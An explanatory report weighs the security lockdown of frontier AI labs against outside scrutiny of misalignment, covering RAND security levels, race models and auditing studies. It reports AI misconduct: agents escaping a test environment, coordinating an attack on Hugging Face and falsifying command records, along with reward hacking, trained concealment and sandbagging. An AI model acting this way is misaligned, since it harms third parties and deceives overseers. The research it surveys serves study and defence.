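# Security lockdown of frontier AI labs and outside scrutiny of misalignment

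## What locking down a frontier lab means

Frontier labs are the companies and projects that train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lockdown means security measures to stop a state from stealing a lab's models or methods, including limits on who may work on them, see them or write about them. Its advocates are mostly concerned about Chinese espionage. Critics object that lockdown also keeps out independent researchers, academic reviewers and public bodies, any of whom might be the first to notice that a model is misaligned.

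A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers intended, whether or not it hides this. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a harmless case from 2016. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says a main reason was that these agents were also chasing a score.

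Anyone watching the boat could see its fault. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that one such failure could be catastrophic once systems are more capable than the people checking them. The dispute over outside scrutiny is largely about these hidden failures.

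Lockdown is also about when outsiders learn what a model can do. Labs use models for their own work before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists, and he expects labs to lengthen that delay. During that time, outsiders can test the model only if the lab gives them access.

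### Four things a lab can lock

The most obvious thing to lock is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research institute RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, while running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are old, but the large gap between them explains why someone would steal the file.

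Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel, reports that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These secrets are much harder to guard than a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes and can sit on a small number of servers. A training trick may fit into a few sentences, and it is recorded in code and chat logs and known to everyone who has used it.

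Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to train any.

A lab can also keep its models' capabilities secret, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in software or carry out most of the lab's own research. And it can withhold the evidence about safety: test results, incident reports and the safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

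Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from theft is different from withholding safety evidence or information about capabilities from the public. A spy who learned only that a model can write excellent malware would still not have the model. Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of lockdown, names only weights and algorithmic secrets as the assets to protect. Kokotajlo expects lab leaders to hide capabilities anyway, for reasons that have little to do with theft, such as fear of a public backlash or of being shut down.

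A lab can tighten security around a model's weights and still tell the public about its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did this with its Astra model, tightening security in the summer of 2026 and then announcing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. Safety evidence is harder to separate from what the lab keeps secret, because an argument that a model is safe may have to describe how the lab trained it, and the training method may be one of the secrets.

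### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of lab security uses a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 report, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. The measures accumulate, so a lab at SL3 has also taken all the measures in SL1 and SL2.

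| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Some of what the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat programme |
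| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to Top Secret rules |

The step from SL3 to SL4, where the attacker becomes a state, matters most in the dispute over lockdown. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-sized operations a year. They run only a handful of SL5-sized ones, but a model that could decide a contest between great powers is a plausible target for such an operation.

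RAND words the top level more weakly than the others, saying that a lab at SL5 could "plausibly" claim to stop most such attacks. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to get there. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* dates only from May 2026.

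### Where the labs stand in late 2026

Outsiders have to estimate the labs' security levels. Thiergart says in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that these levels are not publicly stated anywhere. She guesses that most frontier labs have about finished SL2 and are moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3. If that is right, the labs could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service.

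The labs' own documents, though limited, are consistent with this. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety commitments, quotes the security standard that Anthropic said it had implemented under an earlier version of its policy. The standard was supposed to protect against most attackers but explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic also planned a higher standard against theft by states. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that this plan lacked the detail to be credible. Google DeepMind planned for security levels up to SL4 but described the measures as recommendations.

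OpenAI's recent security steps are better documented than the security level it has reached. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it required its strictest safeguards for all Astra work. Much of that work was paused until staff could move it into the new environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first. This disruption suggests real changes, but an outsider cannot tell from a list of controls which attackers they would stop.

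There is some evidence of security failures. Attack Surface AI describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Access to a model falls short of possession of its weights. A year earlier, TIME's *Exclusive Report* covered a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had heard of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already taking weights from American companies, though he does not point to a known theft.

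Getting better numbers would require auditors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the leading companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

### What "Lock Down the Labs" asks for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, set out the case for going much further in June 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the labs' security at the time little better than that of an ordinary start-up. To withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence, he wrote, they would need roughly the following:

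- air-gapped data centres, meaning ones with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases, both for training models and for running them
- research staff working only in a SCIF, the kind of sealed room in which American officials handle secret intelligence
- security clearances, extreme vetting, repeated integrity tests and constant monitoring of staff, who would also have much less freedom to leave
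- rigid compartments, so that people know only the part of the work they need
- sign-off by several people before anyone can run any code
- close checks on the hardware supply chain, strict limits on outside software, and continual test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

Aschenbrenner cautions that he has no security clearance and so cannot fully describe what such protection would require, and he refers readers to RAND for details. His list resembles SL5. He thinks the labs could provide this protection only with government help, which is one reason for the proposals for a government-run project.

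Several of these measures restrict people more than machines because the things to protect include algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel five-level scale for protecting such secrets, based mainly on compartmentalization. At the fourth level, a lab reviews what its staff publish and post on social media, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report relationships. At the fifth, it forbids remote work on the protected methods, provides living quarters on site and lets nobody work across the most sensitive compartments. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the upper levels would seriously harm productivity and culture, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

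### Outside scrutiny, and the dispute about it

Outside scrutiny means that people the developer neither employs nor directs examine a model or the evidence for its safety.

Independent safety researchers test models themselves, looking for behaviour that the developer missed or did not look for. They depend on access, which labs already restrict for the models most useful to hackers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. In academic review, specialists examine the methods and arguments behind a published claim, such as the claim that a training technique removes deceptive behaviour, and try to reproduce the result or find a flaw in it. They therefore need publication more than access to the model.

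Public accountability is the power of legislators, regulators, courts, journalists and voters to make those in charge explain their decisions and answer for them. It depends on disclosure, and Colville notes that no comprehensive federal rule in the United States guarantees that the public hears about AI incidents. Governments' own access is somewhat separate, since a state can test a model privately without informing its citizens. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats government access separately from that of other groups.

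Critics of lockdown argue that it weakens all three kinds at once, when they matter most. The newest and most capable models, often still in internal deployment, most need guarding, and their misalignment would also do the most damage. Under lockdown, a small group of researchers and executives would decide whether such a system is trustworthy, and Kokotajlo expects they would probably get it wrong without knowing it. They would have commercial or strategic reasons to believe that it is trustworthy. People who might have disputed that conclusion would not have access to the model or the papers, and might not even know there was anything to dispute.

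Defenders of lockdown reply that weak security is also dangerous. Aschenbrenner argues that if a rival can take the weights, the lab loses the lead that might have given it time for careful safety work, and the thief can run the model without any of its safeguards. He adds that isolation is also the first line of defence against a misaligned system, since a lab would want to build and test it where it cannot get out. Arnold (2025), a long-standing critic of excessive government secrecy, agrees with part of this, arguing in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that transparency alone cannot handle the threat. The proposed replacements for the scrutiny that lockdown removes are safety teams inside a government-run project, state bodies that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and arrangements that let approved outsiders examine a model without being able to copy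 it.

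## How a protected lead could buy time for safety

People who want to lock down frontier labs often want it for the sake of safety as well as national power. Aschenbrenner explains the reasoning most fully in *Situational Awareness*. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to investigate a worrying result, but one with a rival close behind can do so only if it is willing to lose its place. If a rival steals the leader's work, the leader loses its head start overnight and can no longer stop without that risk.

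He thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but a lead of one or two months would give it none, because both countries would be rushing to finish. He suggests the margin could be used for six extra months of alignment research. A country two years ahead could do that and still lead by eighteen months, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.

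He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. If Chinese intelligence copied the weights just as American labs were starting to use such a model to build its successors, China could run many copies of it as researchers, even if its own labs had been far behind. China might well skip precautions that an American project would take, and the Americans would feel that they had to hurry too, which would make their own project less safe.

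Stolen weights are dangerous even without a race. The thief can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to remove any restraints the developer built in. Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists as well as China. So a lab might want strong protection for its weights even if it had little or no lead.

Aschenbrenner's precedent comes from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite, a material that can help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly did so. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, had no published figure to check against, and turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. So secrecy can protect a lead. But the German error also survived because the physicists could not compare notes with outsiders, and critics fear roughly the same problem in a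 locked-down lab.

### The price of protection

Aschenbrenner concedes that strict security would slow research, but argues that a country is better off with a national edge that grows at 90% of the normal speed than with no edge because a rival instantly copies everything. A complete theft would erase the country's whole lead, while a 10% slowdown over two years of work would set it back by about two and a half months.

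If only one lab accepts the slowdown, it loses ground to its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping secrets from China. That is why he wants every lab to accept the same slowdown. He also wants them to start early, since he expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and labs with no practice would find it much more disruptive.

The 10% slowdown is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly expected serious harm to productivity at the upper security levels, which could mean a slowdown well above 10%. Aschenbrenner also compares perfect protection with total loss. In practice, security would stop some thefts, and labs without it would still keep some secrets, so security has to prevent enough theft to make up for the slowdown.

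### The lead in a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the link between lead and safety. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

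A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The lead, Δ, is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader has chosen some safety level s. To overtake, the rival must make up for its handicap of Δ by taking fewer precautions, so it has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as

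s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible because s is its chance of success, but if s were above Δ/e, the rival would be tempted to undercut the leader. The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its precautions only to s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for complete safety, the rival could win with precautions of just under 0.8, and it would do so because conceding is worth only 0.5 to it. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises s to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

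| Lead Δ | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster at e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

These numbers have no units, and nobody can say how many months of lead correspond to 0.2. The model also predicts certain disaster when teams are equally capable, which is a sign of how crude it is. It does support the direction of Aschenbrenner's argument, because if theft shrinks Δ, a leader that fully understands its situation will take fewer precautions. Theft can also bring new teams into the race, and Armstrong and colleagues found that when all teams know each other's capabilities, each extra team makes disaster more likely.

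### When knowledge of a rival is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. The first was always the safest, but a lab is unlikely to know nothing about its own capability.

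The comparison between private and public information matters more for lockdown. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the second team is close. When they are private, only a weak team cuts corners, and it wins only if the others are also weak. With enmity at 1 and two teams whose capabilities fall between 0 and 2, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster under private information and 42% under public. But with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance is 56% under private information and 42% under public, so openness is safer. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in the body of the paper but leave it out of their conclusion, which makes the finding sound more general than it is.

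Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a much larger exception. The team with the higher score always wins in the earlier model, but they added luck, controlled by a number m that they call decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one and gives the same Δ/e rule.

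When m is low, meaning the race is less decisive, cutting corners improves a team's chances only slightly, so even close rivals stay fairly careful, and a team that can see it is far behind competes less. Public information is therefore safer than private information. Private information is safer only in highly decisive races, where the danger of a close finish outweighs these benefits. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the switch happens at m = 6.

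Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they were spending heavily to finish it. On this view, countries should be open about capabilities early in a race and more secretive late in it. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many now expect it within a decade. If the path to it has become clearer as well as shorter, the model supports secrecy about capabilities more strongly than it did in 2023.

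A lead can still fail to buy time, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing what they had. The US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the truth came out in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

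The discussion so far concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not knowledge of how to build the technology. Learning about a lab's capabilities can lead a rival to speed up or give up, but stealing the lab's weights makes the rival more capable. The case for guarding weights therefore does not depend on how the dispute about public capabilities is resolved. Neither model includes espionage, since both fix each team's capability at the start, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it as a subject for later work.

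### Whether there is a lead to protect

The size of the American lead is still uncertain in 2026. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists how to measure it as an open question. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. They also doubt that China is trying to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A lead over a country that is not racing for the same goal may be safer than it looks, at least until that country adopts that goal.

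Aschenbrenner's estimate of what the secrets are worth is easier to check. He assumed that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year, so a rival two years behind on methods would need about ten times the computing to keep up. At the historical rate that RAND reports, a halving every eight months, the rival would need eight times as much. Both figures assume that the rival cannot discover the methods for itself. By comparison, Aschenbrenner thought American export controls on advanced chips raised Chinese computing costs perhaps threefold. The US government has since loosened those controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If computing power is part of the lead, chip sales shrink the lead that lockdown is supposed to protect.

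The public evidence of theft is mostly about code and people. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI code. He had pasted it into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. According to Aschenbrenner, Google's security did not catch him copying the code, and he attracted suspicion only by doing things such as launching prominent start-ups in China. Aschenbrenner had also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs. Such recruiting would be legal, and anyone hired would bring their knowledge to ByteDance.

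Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but it is hard to tell whether he was right, because a lab still has its methods after someone copies them and may not notice the theft. Wiblin suspects that China is already taking weights, which he thinks would give its government fuller access to American frontier models than the American government has. In the best-known precedent, spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. That is as long as the entire lead Aschenbrenner hopes to protect.

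A rival can also narrow the gap without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers collected from a stronger one, and an ordinary customer account may be enough to collect them. Keeping the weights on an isolated network doesn't prevent this if customers can still use the model. The lab would have to limit who can use the model and how much, and those limits can also shut out independent testers.

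### Whether the leader would use the time

In the race models, the leader always uses its lead to improve safety, because greater safety raises its own chance of success and it has no other use for the time. A real leader might prefer to extend the lead, release products or build weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be aligned. They think Aschenbrenner simply assumed that the US government would consider safety important.

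In the model, Δ is the gap between the top two teams, whichever countries they are in. If two American labs are a month apart and China is two years behind them both, the leading lab has a lead of one month, and locking China out doesn't lengthen it. To gain more time, the labs would have to merge or agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. So anyone who argues for security on these grounds soon has to argue about who should control AI development.

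The labs seem to want more time. Wiblin describes them as begging for it, and OpenAI's pause in its Astra work shows that a leading lab will sometimes stop. But OpenAI paused to put safeguards in place, which is easier than spending months on an alignment problem with no obvious end while a competitor catches up.

Nobody knows how much time would be enough. Barnett and Scher believe that the understanding needed to go ahead safely could take decades of research, in which case a protected two-year lead would run out long before the work was finished. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful, partly because he expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research themselves. Even on his view, somebody has to notice that a system is misaligned before the lab can decide to use its lead to fix it, because a lab that wrongly believes its model is safe has no reason to slow down.

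### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes the argument on its own premises. It grants that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that racing then defeats its own purpose. If the American project leaks, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If it does not leak, China faces permanent military inferiority and has reason to attack the project before it finishes, perhaps by hacking it or by a limited strike on its data centres.

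They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a war. Its rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might conceal how close it was to building superintelligence, which is hard when others can watch the project's construction, power use and supply chains. Or China might believe that it could still win, and so decide against risking a war. That requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety, because a lead long enough for careful work would also be long enough to frighten a rival.

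The leak seems more worrying than the attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Aschenbrenner most wants a long lead during that same period of rapid self-improvement.

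Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should agree not to race. In their numerical illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone scores 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above about 11%. But the result depends on the payoffs. A country that expected to gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman describe such a case, in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States cared only about survival, it would go ahead and build it.

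Lockdown might also make the race worse by making rivals more hostile. In the race model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, but if enmity also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the chance stays at 60%. Eric Drexler warns in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race has begun, partly because there is no nuclear-style secrecy. If American labs turned into guarded bases, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that one had begun. How strongly they would react is a guess, since no country has yet locked down its labs this way.

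A longer lead does not make every rival more cautious, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile laggard avoids using an unsafe technology unless it catches up with the leader, so there is good reason to keep it behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, report that a wider gap between bitter enemies makes the race more dangerous. Very strong security could also undermine deterrence by sabotage, in which each country holds back because it knows others would disrupt a project that got too far ahead. Barnett and Scher observe that such deterrence needs security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for governments to see and disrupt one another's work.

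A country could protect its weights and still share some of what it knows. In the model called *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other technical discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. Total secrecy would rule out this bargain. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes publishing alignment methods in particular, arguing that they help a rival avoid disaster without helping it train a more powerful model. A test for deceptive answers gives away little, but training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as better behaved. The post accepts that publishing methods that do both may reduce the leader's advantage, and proposes an independent authority to decide what counts as alignment work.

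## What outside researchers find, and the access they need

A lab's lead gives it time to fix a misaligned model only if somebody notices the misalignment. Sometimes outsiders have noticed it, but in experiments, investigators have missed faults that other researchers planted for them to find. The access investigators had made a large difference, though the deepest access was not always the most useful.

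### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an examiner can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds tools such as fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the examiner chooses. White-box access includes the weights and the training data.

| Access level | What the examiner can do | What this helps to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Ask questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Whether the model misbehaves in situations the examiner thinks to try |
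| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model, see some internal signals | Whether the model has abilities it does not show, and how easily its behaviour changes |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal workings, search its training data | Where a behaviour comes from, and whether training rewarded it |

Researchers define these labels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning, training data and source code in a separate "outside-the-box" category. So an auditor who reports white-box access may never have seen the training data, which can matter more than the weights.

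Time and information matter too. An examiner who knows what tests the lab has already run can look for gaps in them, and one with several weeks can design new tests and repeat them. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that a serious audit requires more than querying a model and reading its answers. Two years later, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often still can't do more than that, and the developer decides what access they get.

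### The auditing game

The best-known test of how much access helps auditors is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude a secret goal and asked four teams to find it.

The goal was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that such programs might have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Claude on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit them and, finally, to deny doing so. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that this took months.

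Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find the goal, despite what VentureBeat describes as extensive efforts.

The three successful teams had both weights and data, so the result does not show which mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the data. This is plausible because the documents spelled out the biases that the model had learned to exploit. The test also involved only one model and only one team without deeper access, so a better or luckier team might have succeeded by questioning the model.

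Asking the model to write the user's next message could have helped such a team, because the researchers had trained it to keep its secret when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that this revealed the secret in 1.2% of the original samples, and that having the model complete a text about an assistant revealed it in 11.4%. When they rebuilt the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3, both methods almost always failed, but they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that appeared when it exploited a bias. They ran no contest, so they do not know whether an auditor would have recognised what the pattern meant.

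### When deeper access does not help

A larger experiment found less benefit from looking inside a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model with different sets of tools and make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

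With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied text openings for the target model to complete. Having the target model complete a text is still black-box access, but an ordinary chat window does not allow it. The three best black-box tools all outperformed every tool for reading or altering the model's internal workings. One of those internal tools, intended to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

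The white-box tools helped with some of the easier targets, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They did little for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human experts might have used the same tools better. It also had no access to the training data, so the experiment does not contradict the result of the auditing game. Together, the two results suggest that an outsider may learn more from a sample of the training data than from the weights.

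Permission to train the model can also be more useful than permission to look inside it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide what they can do, which is known as sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours talking to the models and reading their internal activity to identify which ones were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging.

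The second team then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance, and the team identified the sandbagging model it had missed earlier. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team's final score was only two out of five. A developer could use the same training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one investigating team and ten models, including those in a practice game, are too few to give reliable detection rates.

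### Emergent misalignment

In these experiments, the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model. Outsiders can also find problems that nobody has described before. The best example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley and colleagues. Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI led the group, which included co-authors at several universities and research organisations.

Outside researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI's relations with people. Yet the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the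 training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone could not explain it.

The group discovered that a narrow flaw in training data could cause broad misalignment. The misalignment was in a version of GPT-4o that the group had trained itself, and nobody had found it in the product OpenAI sold. The group had grey-box access to GPT-4o and never saw its weights. It also found the effect in openly available models, though usually more weakly.

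The labs then studied the effect using access that the group lacked. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced it to internal patterns associated with different characters, including a "toxic" one, and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways too, this time in realistic training, closer to how labs actually build models. *Nature* published a version of the original study in January 2026. The outside group published first and needed only a service open to any paying customer, though OpenAI or Anthropic might have found the effect eventually.

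### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders got much closer to a real failure in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let three investigators work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

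They learned more as OpenAI gave them more records:

| Visit | Records and help | What the investigators could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 30–31 | About 280 selected transcripts of agents' work, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of which arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | More time, and answers about how OpenAI had chosen the records | The main types of message, and that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
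| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of them already supplied | Who wrote which messages, how the agents organised joint projects, and that some had falsified their records |

OpenAI repeated the investigators' check after the second visit and estimated that the first transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The final set covered a bit over 90%. To test that figure, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in their transcripts, so they did not have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the records were nearly complete.

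They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although they were supposed to work separately, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

The agents were taking a hacking test in which many of the tasks were impossible. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

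At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified records of commands, although the examples the investigators found were small tests. A few agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

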